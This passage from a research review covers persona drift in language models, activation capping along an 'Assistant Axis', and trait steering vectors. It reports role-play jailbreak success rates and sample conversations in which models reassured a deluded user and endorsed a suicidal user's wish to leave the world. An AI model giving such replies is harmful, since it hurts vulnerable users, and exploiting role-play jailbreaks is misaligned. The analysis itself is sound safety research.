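| Persona repeated, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Persona repeated, after movement | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after movement | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Tailored correction, after movement | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

All of them slowed the decline without stopping it. Acting only once the score moved worked no better overall than acting on a schedule. The short reminders had no significant effect for a student with milder symptoms.

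The percentages cover only the period after the eighth message, when the repairs could start to work. Much of the loss had already happened by then. Over the whole conversation, the average fell by 19.9 points without repair and by 7.7 points with tailored corrections, so the corrections reduced the total loss by about 61%, not 87%.

The tailored corrections also had an unfair advantage because the model that wrote them had access to the ratings for the same 18 symptoms that made up the final score. The corrections could therefore specify exactly which symptoms the student should display, which would raise the score whether or not the character became more convincing. Leins and colleagues acknowledge this. They also point out that the corrections use the model's behaviour in the first four messages as their target, so they would preserve any flaws in that early portrayal.

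#### Reasons the repairs may look weaker than they are

In every condition, the researchers removed the inserted text after one reply. Each rating covered two of the student's replies, so the reminder was visible for at most one of them. On average, the score rose by 0.8 points over stretches that included a repetition of the full persona and fell by 5.2 over those that didn't, although the second figure includes the steep early drop. This suggests that the repetition worked while it was visible.

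Repeating the persona after every rating from the second to the sixth helped only slightly more than repeating it three times. But these extra repetitions were also removed from the conversation after one reply. The experiment didn't try the obvious alternative of leaving them in, as Ding and colleagues did with the anchor.

It's also unclear how much of the decline is a fault. The judges rated only the latest four messages. A real student who has already told a friend about the forgotten homework and the wandering attention may well go on to talk about something else, which would lower the rating too. The experiment had no human conversations for comparison. The models probably did lose some of the character, since a fall of 20 points is large, but part of the fall may just reflect a change of subject.

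### What "too fragile" can mean

Developers often write a persona prompt once and expect a distinctive character to last for a hundred rounds. They will probably be disappointed, even if the prompt is detailed and orders the model to stay in character. Larger models do better, and training for consistency may also help, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that personas faded even in the largest models they tested.

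Instructions added late in a session can still work. One short instruction worked after thousands of steps of coding, and its position near the end of the text may even have helped. Models are sensitive to recent text, which lets a persona fade but also makes it easy to refresh.

The difficult case is a character that departs from what training favours. Leins and colleagues could slow the fading of such a character but couldn't stop it, and there are at least two possible reasons. Training may pull models back towards the Assistant too persistently for any reminder to prevent it, or the reminders may have failed because they vanished after one reply. If the second explanation is right, keeping the reminders in place would be an easy fix, and the case for controlling personality inside the model gets weaker. If the first is right, prompts have a limit, and only in this case would step 3 have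 solid support.

Steering wouldn't automatically get past that limit, because a constant push raises a trait's level without stopping its decline.

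## Drift measured and limited inside the model

A rule that acts only when a persona has drifted might stop it from fading, but the rule needs a running measurement of how far the persona has moved. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built both for three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their measurements are relevant to step 1, the claim that personality shifts with context. Their rule is a direct test of step 4, the claim that directions inside the model allow steadier control with acceptable drawbacks.

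### How they found the axis

The researchers listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, and wrote five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" Each model answered every question under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role.

An LLM judge sorted the responses by whether the model had taken on the role fully, partly (while still identifying as an AI) or not at all. The researchers discarded the last group. For each role, they averaged the activations over the remaining responses, keeping full and partial role-play separate. This produced 377 to 463 vectors per model. They also recorded 1,200 responses to the same questions from the model's default Assistant.

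Lu and colleagues then ran a principal component analysis on the role vectors. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. They call the resulting map "persona space". It is fairly simple, because between 4 and 19 directions account for 70% of the variation among the roles.

The main direction runs from consultants at one end to ghosts at the other. The researchers did not include the default Assistant in the analysis, but when they measured its position along this direction, it was within 3% of the consultant end. On the next nine directions, it was much closer to the middle. So these characters differ mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant. The method did not guarantee that result, but it may have made it more likely, because the partial role-play vectors came from responses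 in which the model still called itself an AI.

For their experiments the researchers used a simpler direction, which they call the Assistant Axis:

v = (average activation of the default Assistant) − (average of the fully role-played roles)

This is a difference of means, like the steering vectors described earlier. It points in roughly the same direction as the main component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at each model's middle layer (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The exact list of roles seems to matter little. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt Qwen's axis from only 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions, and their version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the original.

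Steering showed that the axis affects behaviour. Lu and colleagues told Qwen that it was an economist and asked where it came from. Its answer named the company that had developed it, but when they pushed its activations away from the Assistant, its answer gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Pushing harder tended to produce mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role, and one of Llama's replies as a planner gave its name as Ka'zion.

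### Where the models drifted

To look for drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the users in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk about emotional problems, and philosophical discussion of AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind for every pairing of model and simulated user, each up to 15 turns long. The studied models had no system prompt, so any movement was away from their default persona. The researchers projected each reply's average activation onto the axis.

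The models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code, and mostly did when they helped with writing. Gemma drifted somewhat in the writing conversations, probably because some users wanted a particular creative voice. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three models moved well away from the Assistant end, regardless of which of three language models played the user.

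The coding result may not contradict the shift that Ding and colleagues found in long coding sessions. That shift was mostly in how freely models talked about their own tastes, which may never come up in a short conversation about code.

People checked that the simulated conversations seemed natural, but the simulated users were not typical. One was a media artist who treats chats with language models as "gardening thought-space". The simulated users were also told that the purpose was to evoke "interesting persona behavior" in the other model. So the experiment shows which topics can make a model's personality drift, but not how often this happens with real users.

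Movement along the axis isn't always a fault, either. One simulated user described going to a pottery class with hands that shook badly. A good reply to that should probably sound less like a consultant than a good reply about a software bug would.

### Does the drift build up?

Anthropic describes the models as steadily drifting away in these conversations, and the average projection often fell from turn to turn. This could happen in at least two ways. Each message might push the model a little further, so that the movement builds up. Or the model might react only to the latest message, with the projection falling because the messages become more emotional or more probing.

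The invented projections below show how the predictions of these accounts differ. In the middle column, a worried message lowers the projection by 2 and a coding question doesn't change it. In the right-hand column, a worried message always sets the projection to 8 and a coding question always sets it to 10.

| User's message | If movement builds up | If the model reacts to the latest message |
|---|---|---|
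| Coding question | 10 | 10 |
| Worry | 8 | 8 |
| Worry | 6 | 8 |
| Coding question | 6 | 10 |

If movement builds up across messages, the type of message exactly predicts the change in the projection but not its value, which is 10 after one coding question and 6 after another. If the model reacts only to the latest message, the type of message exactly predicts the projection's value but not the change, since the first worry lowers the projection by 2 and the second doesn't lower it at all.

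Lu and colleagues ran this comparison on about 15,000 user messages per model. They converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used those numbers to predict the reply's projection. The predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation (R²) in the projection, but only about 10% of the variation in its change from the previous reply. These results fit the right-hand column much better, so most of this movement is probably not gradual erosion.

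The result doesn't rule out an effect of history. Therapy and coding have such different average positions that distinguishing between the two topics would be enough to predict position fairly well. The messages also reflect the conversation so far, since a user who has received nine warm replies writes a different tenth message. A cleaner test would send an identical message early and late in a conversation and compare the projections. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did the equivalent with their test questions, and the answers changed, so history matters for assigned characters.

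One example conversation in *The Assistant Axis* suggests that both the latest message and the earlier conversation affect drift. The user began by instructing Qwen to play a criminal, and the projection onto the Assistant axis dropped at once. It rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations and fell again when the user asked about the character's background. After several more explanations, it returned to the Assistant's usual range. Qwen, which had complied with earlier harmful requests, then refused one in half of the repeated runs.

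If the latest message largely determines the persona, a well-placed reminder should work, as it did in the coding sessions. That would weaken step 3, the claim that better prompting can't repair the shift.

### Distance from the Assistant and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether it matters if a model moves along the axis. In the first turn, the model played one of the 275 roles and answered a harmless question. In the second, the user asked one of 440 harmful questions. They then compared the model's projection onto the axis in the first turn with the share of harmful answers in the second.

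The further a model was from the Assistant, the more often it gave harmful answers. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude, so distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Among models far from it, harm depended heavily on the role. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon was more harmful.

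A low projection is therefore a reason to look more closely at a conversation, not proof that something has gone wrong. The researchers also assigned the model's roles in this experiment. Telling the model to play a demon both lowers the projection and encourages bad behaviour, so part of the correlation may come from the prompts. The correlation might be weaker in the therapy-like conversations, which had no such prompts.

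Some conversations without assigned roles did go badly. In one, a simulated user became convinced they had discovered something about Qwen's consciousness. Qwen hedged at first, but when the user later mentioned that relatives were worried, it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, a user in distress became attached to Llama, withdrew from other people and eventually hinted at suicide, and Llama endorsed the idea of leaving the world behind. The projection fell as both conversations went on.

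These examples are the best support so far for step 2, the claim that the shift is a fault, because no reasonable developer or user would want those replies. But the researchers set out to produce concerning behaviour, so the examples don't show how common it is. It's also hard to separate persona drift from sycophancy, since in both cases the model told the user what they seemed to want to hear.

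### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues' remedy is called activation capping. At each chosen layer it applies this rule:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the current activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, and τ is a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5:

- If the projection is 2, then 2 − 5 = −3, which is less than 0, so the minimum is −3. Subtracting −3v means adding 3v, and the projection rises to 5.
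- If the projection is 6, then 6 − 5 = 1. The minimum of 1 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes.

Despite its name, this version of the rule sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which applies the same idea to a different direction, calls a minimum on the projection a "floor" and a maximum a "cap". Reversing the direction turns one into the other.

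Capping therefore shrinks the gap between the two projections from 4 to 1, which provides the steadiness that step 4 requires. Ordinary steering would leave the gap at 4.

#### Choosing the threshold and the layers

The researchers chose the rule's threshold from the projections of 912,000 responses, some from the default Assistant and the rest from the model under other instructions. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best trade-off between preventing harmful answers and preserving abilities, and it was close to the default Assistant's average projection.

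The paper found that capping had to cover several neighbouring layers to have a useful effect, so its experiments varied both the number of layers and their depth. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. The paper reports no capping results for Gemma.

Capping may be slightly more intrusive than Anthropic suggests when it presents the method as a light intervention that leaves most behaviour alone. If the threshold is near the Assistant's average projection, and its projections are spread evenly around that average, then nearly half of its ordinary activations fall below the threshold and are adjusted, though often only slightly.

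### Fewer harmful answers at little cost

The researchers tested capping on 1,100 attacks that tell the model to play someone who would willingly help with harmful requests. Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% (roughly 50% in Anthropic's summary). The capped models did about as well as before on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings improved the scores slightly.

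Capping restores much of the models' normal caution, but many attacks still work. Without any intervention, the three models gave harmful responses to between 65% and 89% of such attacks. If capping removed 60% of these responses, the rate would still be between 26% and 35%. For similar questions without an attack, the rate was at most 4.5%.

In the example conversations, the researchers sent the same user messages again with capping on. Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions, and Llama responded to the signs of serious distress by gently suggesting contact with other people. Because the user messages were fixed, the test can't show whether a real user would have become calmer or pushed harder after these better replies.

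#### Would it work as well on new tests?

The researchers chose the best of many settings using the same attacks and benchmarks on which they report the results. The best score is partly due to luck, so the chosen setting will usually do somewhat worse on new tests. The example conversations are a partial check, but there were only a few.

Other studies make the main findings more likely to hold up. Yoo and colleagues tested Qwen with a different attack in nine languages. They used ordinary steering towards the Assistant instead of capping, and the share of clearly harmful answers fell from 51% to 23%.

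Separate evidence suggests that intervening only when necessary helps. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B and a newer Qwen model system prompts that made them dishonest or dismissive, then tried to restore honesty and compassion by steering. One method added the same vector to every token. Two others changed only the tokens whose projections fell below a threshold. All three substantially restored the traits, but steering every token damaged the models' general abilities the most and made them repeat themselves much more in longer conversations.

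One of the selective methods reduced Llama's abilities when it steered towards honesty. These methods also move an activation past the threshold, whereas capping moves it only up to the threshold. Still, they follow the same principle as capping, and the comparison supports that principle over a constant push.

#### Costs that the benchmarks don't cover

None of the four benchmarks tests fiction or role-play, where capping seems most likely to do harm. Requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant. A novelist who asks for a rougher, more ironic voice wants that movement, and capping would limit it.

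Capping along this axis also doesn't help a developer whose persona is far from the Assistant. The simulated student with ADHD and the vampire Lestat drifted towards the default persona, and capping would push them the same way. A developer could in principle build an axis for the student and set a minimum on that, but Lu and colleagues tested capping only for keeping the model in its Assistant persona.

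They also compared capped models only with uncapped ones. They didn't try a system prompt telling the model to stay grounded with distressed users, or a reminder halfway through the conversation. The results therefore support step 4 but offer little support for step 3.

All three models were well behind the best available when the study came out. The researchers needed access to activations, which ruled out commercial models. Only Qwen had been trained in step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers switched its reasoning mode off. Developers can apply capping to their own models, but a newer model might drift less from its Assistant persona, leaving less for capping to fix.

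### One number for a whole character

The projection measures how far a model is from the Assistant, but not which trait has changed. A model that has become bitter could have the same projection as one that has become giddy, just as the angel and the demon did. Telling them apart requires vectors for single traits.

Conversely, the projection may miss some changes. If a trait's direction is at right angles to the axis, the trait can change a great deal while the projection stays the same. A model could in principle become more flattering and still measure as a normal Assistant, so capping would have no effect.

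The projection may also move for reasons that have little to do with persona. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which uses a similar axis, points out that a change in any direction that partly overlaps with the axis will shift the projection, so it estimates how much random directions move the projection through overlap alone. The drift experiment had no such correction. Lu and colleagues built the axis by having every role answer the same questions, so the topic cancelled out. In the conversations, the topics differed, and some of the projection's drop during therapy-like talk could come from emotional language itself.

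For the same reason, restoring the projection may not restore the behaviour. Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B along the axis and brought its projection back, but their judge's scores didn't recover. The behaviour the judge scored may depend on something other than this axis. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a normal projection as proof that the model is behaving as intended.

### The threshold in other languages

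Lu and colleagues worked in English. Yoo and colleagues built a separate axis for Qwen 3 32B in each of 31 languages, using machine-translated prompts. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Measurement noise explains only a little of this variation, since two separately built Swahili axes had a similarity of 0.886 to each other. Languages with less text on the web generally had axes less similar to the English one, although Chinese was a clear exception.

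The difference in direction had only a small effect on steering. When the researchers pushed the model away from the Assistant, each language's own axis raised the rate of harmful answers by 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did. An English axis therefore seems usable in other languages, at least for this kind of steering.

The threshold is a bigger problem, because the default Assistant's average projection was below the English threshold in all 30 other languages. A cap set in English would therefore alter the model's ordinary replies in all of them, and most in the languages with the least text. Yoo and colleagues didn't test the effect on those replies, but a developer with users in several languages would probably need to set a separate threshold for each.

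## Setting single traits with steering vectors

The Assistant Axis covers a whole character, but researchers have also built vectors for single traits and used them to measure and set those traits. These experiments test step 4, the claim that directions inside the model represent traits more consistently than prompts do and allow control with acceptable side effects.

### Reading a trait from the activations

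In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) propose persona-vector neutrality interpolation (PVNI), which measures where a model's ordinary behaviour lies between two extremes.

To measure extraversion, the researchers have the model answer open-ended questions, such as how it would spend a free evening, under three prompts. One calls for an outgoing character, one for a reserved character, and one is neutral. An LLM judge scores the outgoing and reserved answers from 0 to 100, but it never scores the neutral ones. The activations determine where those belong:

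weight = ⟨n, v⟩ / ⟨v, v⟩

v is the steering vector for extraversion, and n is the average neutral activation minus the average reserved one. The brackets mean multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. A weight of 0 means the neutral answers are at the reserved end, and 1 means they are at the outgoing end. In the earlier toy model, v was (3, 4) and the reserved average was (2, −2). If the neutral average is (1, 1), then n = (−1, 3) and the weight is (−3 + 12) / 25 = 0.36.

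The weight then sets the score:

score = reserved score + weight × (outgoing score − reserved score)

For Qwen 2.5 7B, the judge gave the reserved answers an average of 15.0 and the outgoing ones 75.5. The final extraversion score was 42.9, which implies a weight of about 0.461, since 15.0 + 0.461 × (75.5 − 15.0) = 42.9.

Ma and colleagues compared PVNI with two questionnaires and with a judge's scores for free-form answers. They ran each method with ten sets of questions. The table shows the standard deviations of Qwen's scores across the ten sets, on a 100-point scale.

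| Trait | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Judged answers | PVNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 6.4 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 7.2 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Extraversion | 10.5 | 12.8 | 15.3 | 2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 5.9 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Neuroticism | 18.1 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 0.8 |

PVNI varied least for every trait in all three models tested, although for Qwen's agreeableness it varied only 0.01 points less than the judged answers did.

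### How much of the steadiness is built in

Some of this steadiness comes from the arithmetic, because Ma and colleagues limit the weight to between 0 and 1, which keeps the score between the two extremes. For agreeableness, those extremes are close together. Qwen scored 80.5 under the prompt meant to suppress the trait and 98.5 under the opposite prompt, so changing the weight by 0.1 moves the score by only 1.8 points. Extraversion is a fairer test because its range is about 60 points, and PVNI still varied far less than the other methods there.

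The researchers also ran a second, unequal comparison in which they reworded the role-play instructions. They added a line such as "Adopt a consistent persona" to the questionnaire itself, but for PVNI they reworded only the prompts for the two extremes. The neutral answers, which PVNI is supposed to measure, apparently came from the same prompt each time.

A steady score can also be wrong. For neuroticism, PVNI gave the three models 32, 35 and 36, while the judge gave their free-form answers 12, 15 and 29. Ma and colleagues defend PVNI's validity by citing correlations of 0.95 or more between its profiles and the judged ones for the two models they checked, but each correlation is calculated from only five traits. Both models score high on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and lower on the other two, so almost any sensible method would agree with the judge on that pattern.

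PVNI could still help with step 1, the claim that personality shifts with context, because a less noisy reading makes a real shift easier to detect. But the researchers mostly used single questions and answers, so they didn't test whether the reading stays steady, or changes when it should, over a long conversation.

### Scaling and combining trait vectors

Feng and colleagues used trait vectors to change behaviour. Their system, PERSONA, has a separate vector for each end of each Big Five trait, such as "outgoing" and "solitary". The table gives the judge's scores, from 0 to 100, for how strongly Qwen 2.5 7B expressed five of these ten qualities at different steering coefficients.

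| Quality | −1 | 0 (unsteered) | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The outgoing vector works as hoped. The dependable vector can't add much, because the model already scores near the top of the scale for dependability. The self-interested vector has little effect, which the researchers attribute to safety training. That resistance doesn't seem to be general, since they steered Llama 3 8B to an antagonism score of 4.75 out of 5 on another benchmark.

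A steering vector's effect depends heavily on the layer where it is applied. With a coefficient of 1, the careless vector produced a score of 84.4 at layer 20, but only 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25.

These numbers also cast doubt on PVNI's straight-line assumption. An unsteered model has a coefficient of 0, which is a third of the way from −1 to 2. If nervousness rose in a straight line between those ends, the unsteered score would be 6.6 + 90.2/3, or about 37, but it was 13. Prompts may not move activations along the same curve, but a curve like this would explain why PVNI's neuroticism scores are so much higher than the judge's.

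Vectors can also be combined. Adding the inventive and nervous vectors gave scores of 87.9 and 44.8, almost the same as using each vector alone (88.4 and 45.6). Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high while lowering agreeableness.

### What PERSONA's win rates measure

One part of PERSONA sets new coefficients before every reply. The model reads a description of its character and the user's message, then predicts an adjustment from −2 to 2 for each Big Five trait. The software ignores adjustments smaller than 0.5 in either direction, combines the vectors for the rest, and adds the result to the model's activations as it writes. This adds about 0.6 seconds per reply.

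Feng and colleagues tested it on 100 dialogues with eight scenarios each. In one scenario, the model plays a food truck owner who is supposed to sound overwhelmed. He has a long queue and hasn't started preparing for the next day when a local association invites him to its weekly meetings. The unsteered model politely considers the invitation, while the steered model begins, "Yeah, yeah, I hear you."

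A judge compared steered and unsteered replies from the same model. The steered replies won between 73.2% (Ministral 8B) and 90.8% (Qwen3 4B) of the time. On the depth and relevance of the information, they won only 48% to 61% of the time across the six models in the main comparison.

The figure of "up to 91%" means that one small model usually did better with steering than without it. Some of the benefit may not come from the vectors, because the steered model first predicted what adjustments the situation called for, while the unsteered model answered directly. Giving the unsteered model the same predicted adjustments in words would have separated the effect of the vectors from the effect of this extra step.

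The benchmark also rewards traits that change to suit the situation. The food truck owner should sound different when he is swamped, so a system that kept every trait constant would do badly. The results are therefore decent evidence that vectors can produce a wanted change, but they don't show that vectors hold a trait steady across contexts. They also fit poorly with the claim in step 2 that shifts with context are a fault, because the goal here is the right shift.

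Steering barely changed the models' scores on two standard tests of knowledge and truthfulness. On the general knowledge test, however, the system predicted coefficients near zero, so it was hardly steering. The result shows that the system avoids unneeded steering, which is useful, but not that strong steering is harmless.

### Giving the coefficient a meaning

A developer who wants a model to be moderately humorous needs to know which coefficient to use. This is hard because the same coefficient can affect traits by different amounts. In the PERSONA table, a coefficient of 1 raises carelessness by 81 points but nervousness by 33. Its effect may also differ in another model.

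Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, let the developer request a score instead. They tried 13 strengths on ten questions, had a judge score the answers, and fitted a curve that can rise or stay flat but never fall. The software uses this curve to find the strength that matches the requested score. Suppose a strength of 1.0 gives an average score of 40 and 1.25 gives 50. A request for 46 is six-tenths of the way between them, so the software uses 1.15.

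Jin and colleagues trained a small network that takes an activation and a description of a trait, and moves the activation in three steps. The strength controls how far the network moves the activation, and is not an ordinary steering coefficient. One network per model handles all seven traits they studied: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, optimistic, impolite, humorous and apathetic.

The steering strength needed to reach a given trait score depends on the model and its training. A sycophancy score of 40 required a strength of 0.38 in Llama 3.1 8B, 1.11 in Qwen3 8B and 0.30 in Gemma 3 4B. After further training of the Qwen model, the strength required for a score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. Anyone who updates a model therefore has to recalibrate the strength.

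They requested scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 on each of the seven traits, for a total of 28 requests per model. They counted a request as reachable if it fell within the fitted curve's range, and tested the chosen strengths on ten new questions. The last column of the table gives the number of reachable requests with an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100.

| Model | Reachable requests | Average error (points) | Reachable and coherent |
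|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 of 28 | 6.1 | 19 of 28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20 of 28 | 6.2 | 20 of 28 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14 of 28 | 4.7 | 13 of 28 |

Errors of this size are small enough for the method to be useful. When the researchers set targets of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for Qwen's sycophancy score, they got 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. But Gemma's low average error covers only the half of the targets it could reach, and some individual errors were large. Llama, for example, scored 38.3 for hallucination when the target was 20.

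The method could not meet many requests because it can only strengthen a trait. If a model already scores 70 for optimism, the method cannot lower the score to 40. Each model could reach only one of the four optimism levels.

Calibration also works with plain steering vectors. In a smaller test on Qwen with three traits, plain steering reached nine of twelve requests with an average error of 8.2 points, while the trained network reached eleven with an average error of 6.2. The two averages cover different requests, so they don't show that the network is more accurate. The network's clearer advantage is in how high it can raise the "evil" score. With average coherence kept at 75 or more, it could raise Qwen's score to 71.5, while plain steering could raise it to only 3.3 and so fails step 4 for this trait in this model. For sycophancy and hallucination, plain steering did slightly better than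 the network.

The requested score is an average over many questions and answers, so a single reply can be far from it. The replies were also short, at most 256 tokens each. Jin and colleagues didn't test whether a setting that gives a score of 60 at the start of a conversation still gives 60 after a hundred rounds, and the claim about steadiness depends on this.

### Can one trait change alone?

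A shop may want its chatbot to be outgoing without becoming careless with orders. This is possible only if the two traits can be separated inside the model.

Feng and colleagues' measurements poorly fit their description of the vectors as approximately orthogonal, or nearly at right angles. If two vectors are orthogonal, moving the model along one doesn't move it along the other, and their cosine similarity is 0. The similarity is 0.635 between the outgoing and careless vectors and 0.751 between the calm and dependable ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that the vectors reflect stereotypes in the training text, where calm people are often reliable.

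They argue that the overlap does little harm in practice because side effects stay below 20% of the main effect. That was true when they steered towards nervousness with a coefficient of 2, which raised the nervousness score by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4 (18% as much). But with a coefficient of 1, nervousness rose by 32.6 points and carelessness by 7.7 (24%). In another test, they kept the outgoing coefficient at 1 and raised the compassionate one from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose by 13.1 points and extraversion by only 1.9, so those two traits seem fairly separate. They didn't report the same test for outgoing and careless.

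Steering also affected behaviour that has no obvious connection with the trait. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 7B gave unsafe answers to 25.3% of a set of harmful requests. Steering it to be more inventive raised this to 29.8%, and steering it to be more conventional lowered it to 20.5%. These changes are modest, but a developer who makes a model more inventive probably doesn't expect its safety to change.

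#### Five vectors and one disposition

Even vectors at right angles to each other can have the same effect on behaviour. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, built vectors for five traits that matter in AI agents: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference. The model, Qwen 3.5 35B, worked on 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were requests for help.

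The autonomy vector worked well. With a coefficient of 2, requests for help fell from 1.04 per task to 0.12, and other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10. But all five vectors made the model ask for help less often, even the deference vector, which should presumably have made it ask more. Although no two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.09, Yap concludes that they all act on one disposition, the tendency to act independently instead of deferring to the user.

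This conclusion is probably too strong. A task counted as autonomous if the model never asked for help, and as deferential if it asked at least once, so those two scores had to move in opposite directions. A model that did nothing also counted as autonomous. The persistence and risk-taking vectors had the largest effects on the autonomy score, but they mostly stopped the model from asking without making it do anything else. The other three vectors led to more independent work, but of different kinds. For example, 48% of tool calls ran code with the autonomy vector, while 88% were web searches with the tool-use vector.

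The vectors also come from several layers, which makes the angles between them hard to interpret. Only the tool-use and risk-taking vectors share a layer. Both predicted almost equally well whether a prompt called for their trait (R² of about 0.79), but only the tool-use vector led to new actions when used for steering. A direction can therefore predict a trait well but fail to set it, so even if a reading such as PVNI's is accurate, steering along the same direction may not work.

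#### Do the Big Five directions depend on one another?

Yap's traits aren't the Big Five, but other work raises similar doubts about the Big Five. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* reports that the Big Five directions share a low-dimensional subspace. This implies overlap only if the subspace has fewer than five dimensions, since any five directions fit into five. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a more direct result by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, who found that Big Five steering directions depend on one another and that making directions geometrically independent doesn't guarantee independent effects on behaviour.

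Zai and colleagues tested whether the direction for a combination of traits can be built from the directions for the single traits. They used eight styles of thinking from Carl Jung's theory of personality, which they acknowledge has much weaker scientific support than the Big Five. They found a direction for characters who scored high on two styles at once, then tried to rebuild it from the two separate directions. On average, the part they couldn't rebuild was 0.38 times as long as the joint direction in Llama, 0.35 in Qwen and 0.19 in Gemma. In Llama, the separate directions therefore account for about 86% of the squared length (1 − 0.38²). Adding vectors approximates the combined direction well, but not exactly. The researchers didn't check whether the missing part affects behaviour.

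Cosine similarity between trait vectors is a poor guide to how much steering one trait will change another. The nervous and careless vectors overlap heavily (0.601), but steering along one had a fairly small effect on the other trait. Yap's vectors hardly overlap, yet they had a large effect in common. A developer who wants to change only one trait therefore has to measure the others after steering. We shouldn't expect the traits to be perfectly independent, since the Big Five are correlated in people too. If nervous people tend to be a little more careless, a model that reproduces this may imitate a nervous person better without being a better shop assistant.

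### Words and choices in economic games

In *The Personality Illusion*, persona prompts changed models' self-reports much more than their behaviour. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested whether steering does better at changing behaviour. They built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5 7B from its answers to 50 moral dilemmas, then had the model play economic games.

Steering towards altruism changed the model's decisions as well as its wording. In the Dictator Game, the simplest game tested, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and $55 with a coefficient of 3. It also explained its choices differently, using the word "utility" 1.5 times per response at −3 and almost never at 3. Steering towards altruism also made it more generous when it proposed how to split money and when it compensated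 a player it had harmed.

Steering away from altruism was less reliable. Down to a coefficient of −2, the model became slightly more selfish, but at more negative coefficients its offers in two games rose again. Selfishness may not be the opposite direction from altruism. The model's responses also became less coherent at extreme coefficients, which may explain some of the higher offers.

The researchers used three measures: an LLM judge's rating of the response, the projection of the activations onto the vector, and the model's actual choice. When they prompted the model to be altruistic, the ratings, the projections and the generosity of its choices generally rose together. They don't report projections for the steered games. Adding the vector raises the projection whatever the model does, so the useful comparison under steering is between the rating and the choice.

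The model's ratings didn't always match its behavior. When it decided how much to pay a player it had harmed, steering with a coefficient of 5 tripled its altruism rating but raised the payment by only 50%.

For forgiveness, the judge's ratings and the model's choices sometimes moved in opposite directions. Sun and Zhang built a forgiveness vector in the same way and tested it in games where another player had behaved badly. The judge rated the steered responses as more forgiving in every game, but in several, the model's choices became less forgiving as the coefficient rose. In one game, the other player had taken more than a fair share of the money, and the model could pay $5 to make that player lose $15. Steering towards forgiveness made the model choose this punishment more often.

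In a trust game, the model could send money to a partner who had previously kept everything. The amount sent would triple, and the partner could return some of it. With strong steering, the model sent around $30 as a cautious first step in "rebuilding confidence". Without steering, its responses were more likely to express sympathy for the partner's difficulties and focus on the possible gains from investing. One could defend the cautious approach as forgiveness, since forgiving someone doesn't require trusting them with all your money, but it's harder to defend paying to punish someone that way.

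The study covers one small model and a few short games, so it can't show how common such reversals are. But they would be easy to miss, because most research on trait vectors measures traits by having a judge rate text. Calibrating a vector against those ratings wouldn't reveal them either. If a developer calibrated the forgiveness vector this way and requested a higher score, the model would sound more forgiving but, at least in the punishment game, punish more.

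## Prompting, steering and training compared

Both steering and the instruction "be outgoing" can make a model outgoing. Step 3 of the argument is that better prompting can't hold a trait steady, and step 4 is that steering can, with acceptable side effects. To test either claim, researchers have to give both methods the same task and score them the same way. Several teams have done this, mostly with small open models. Some also trained the trait into the model, an option the four steps leave out.

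### From a broad trait to a single word

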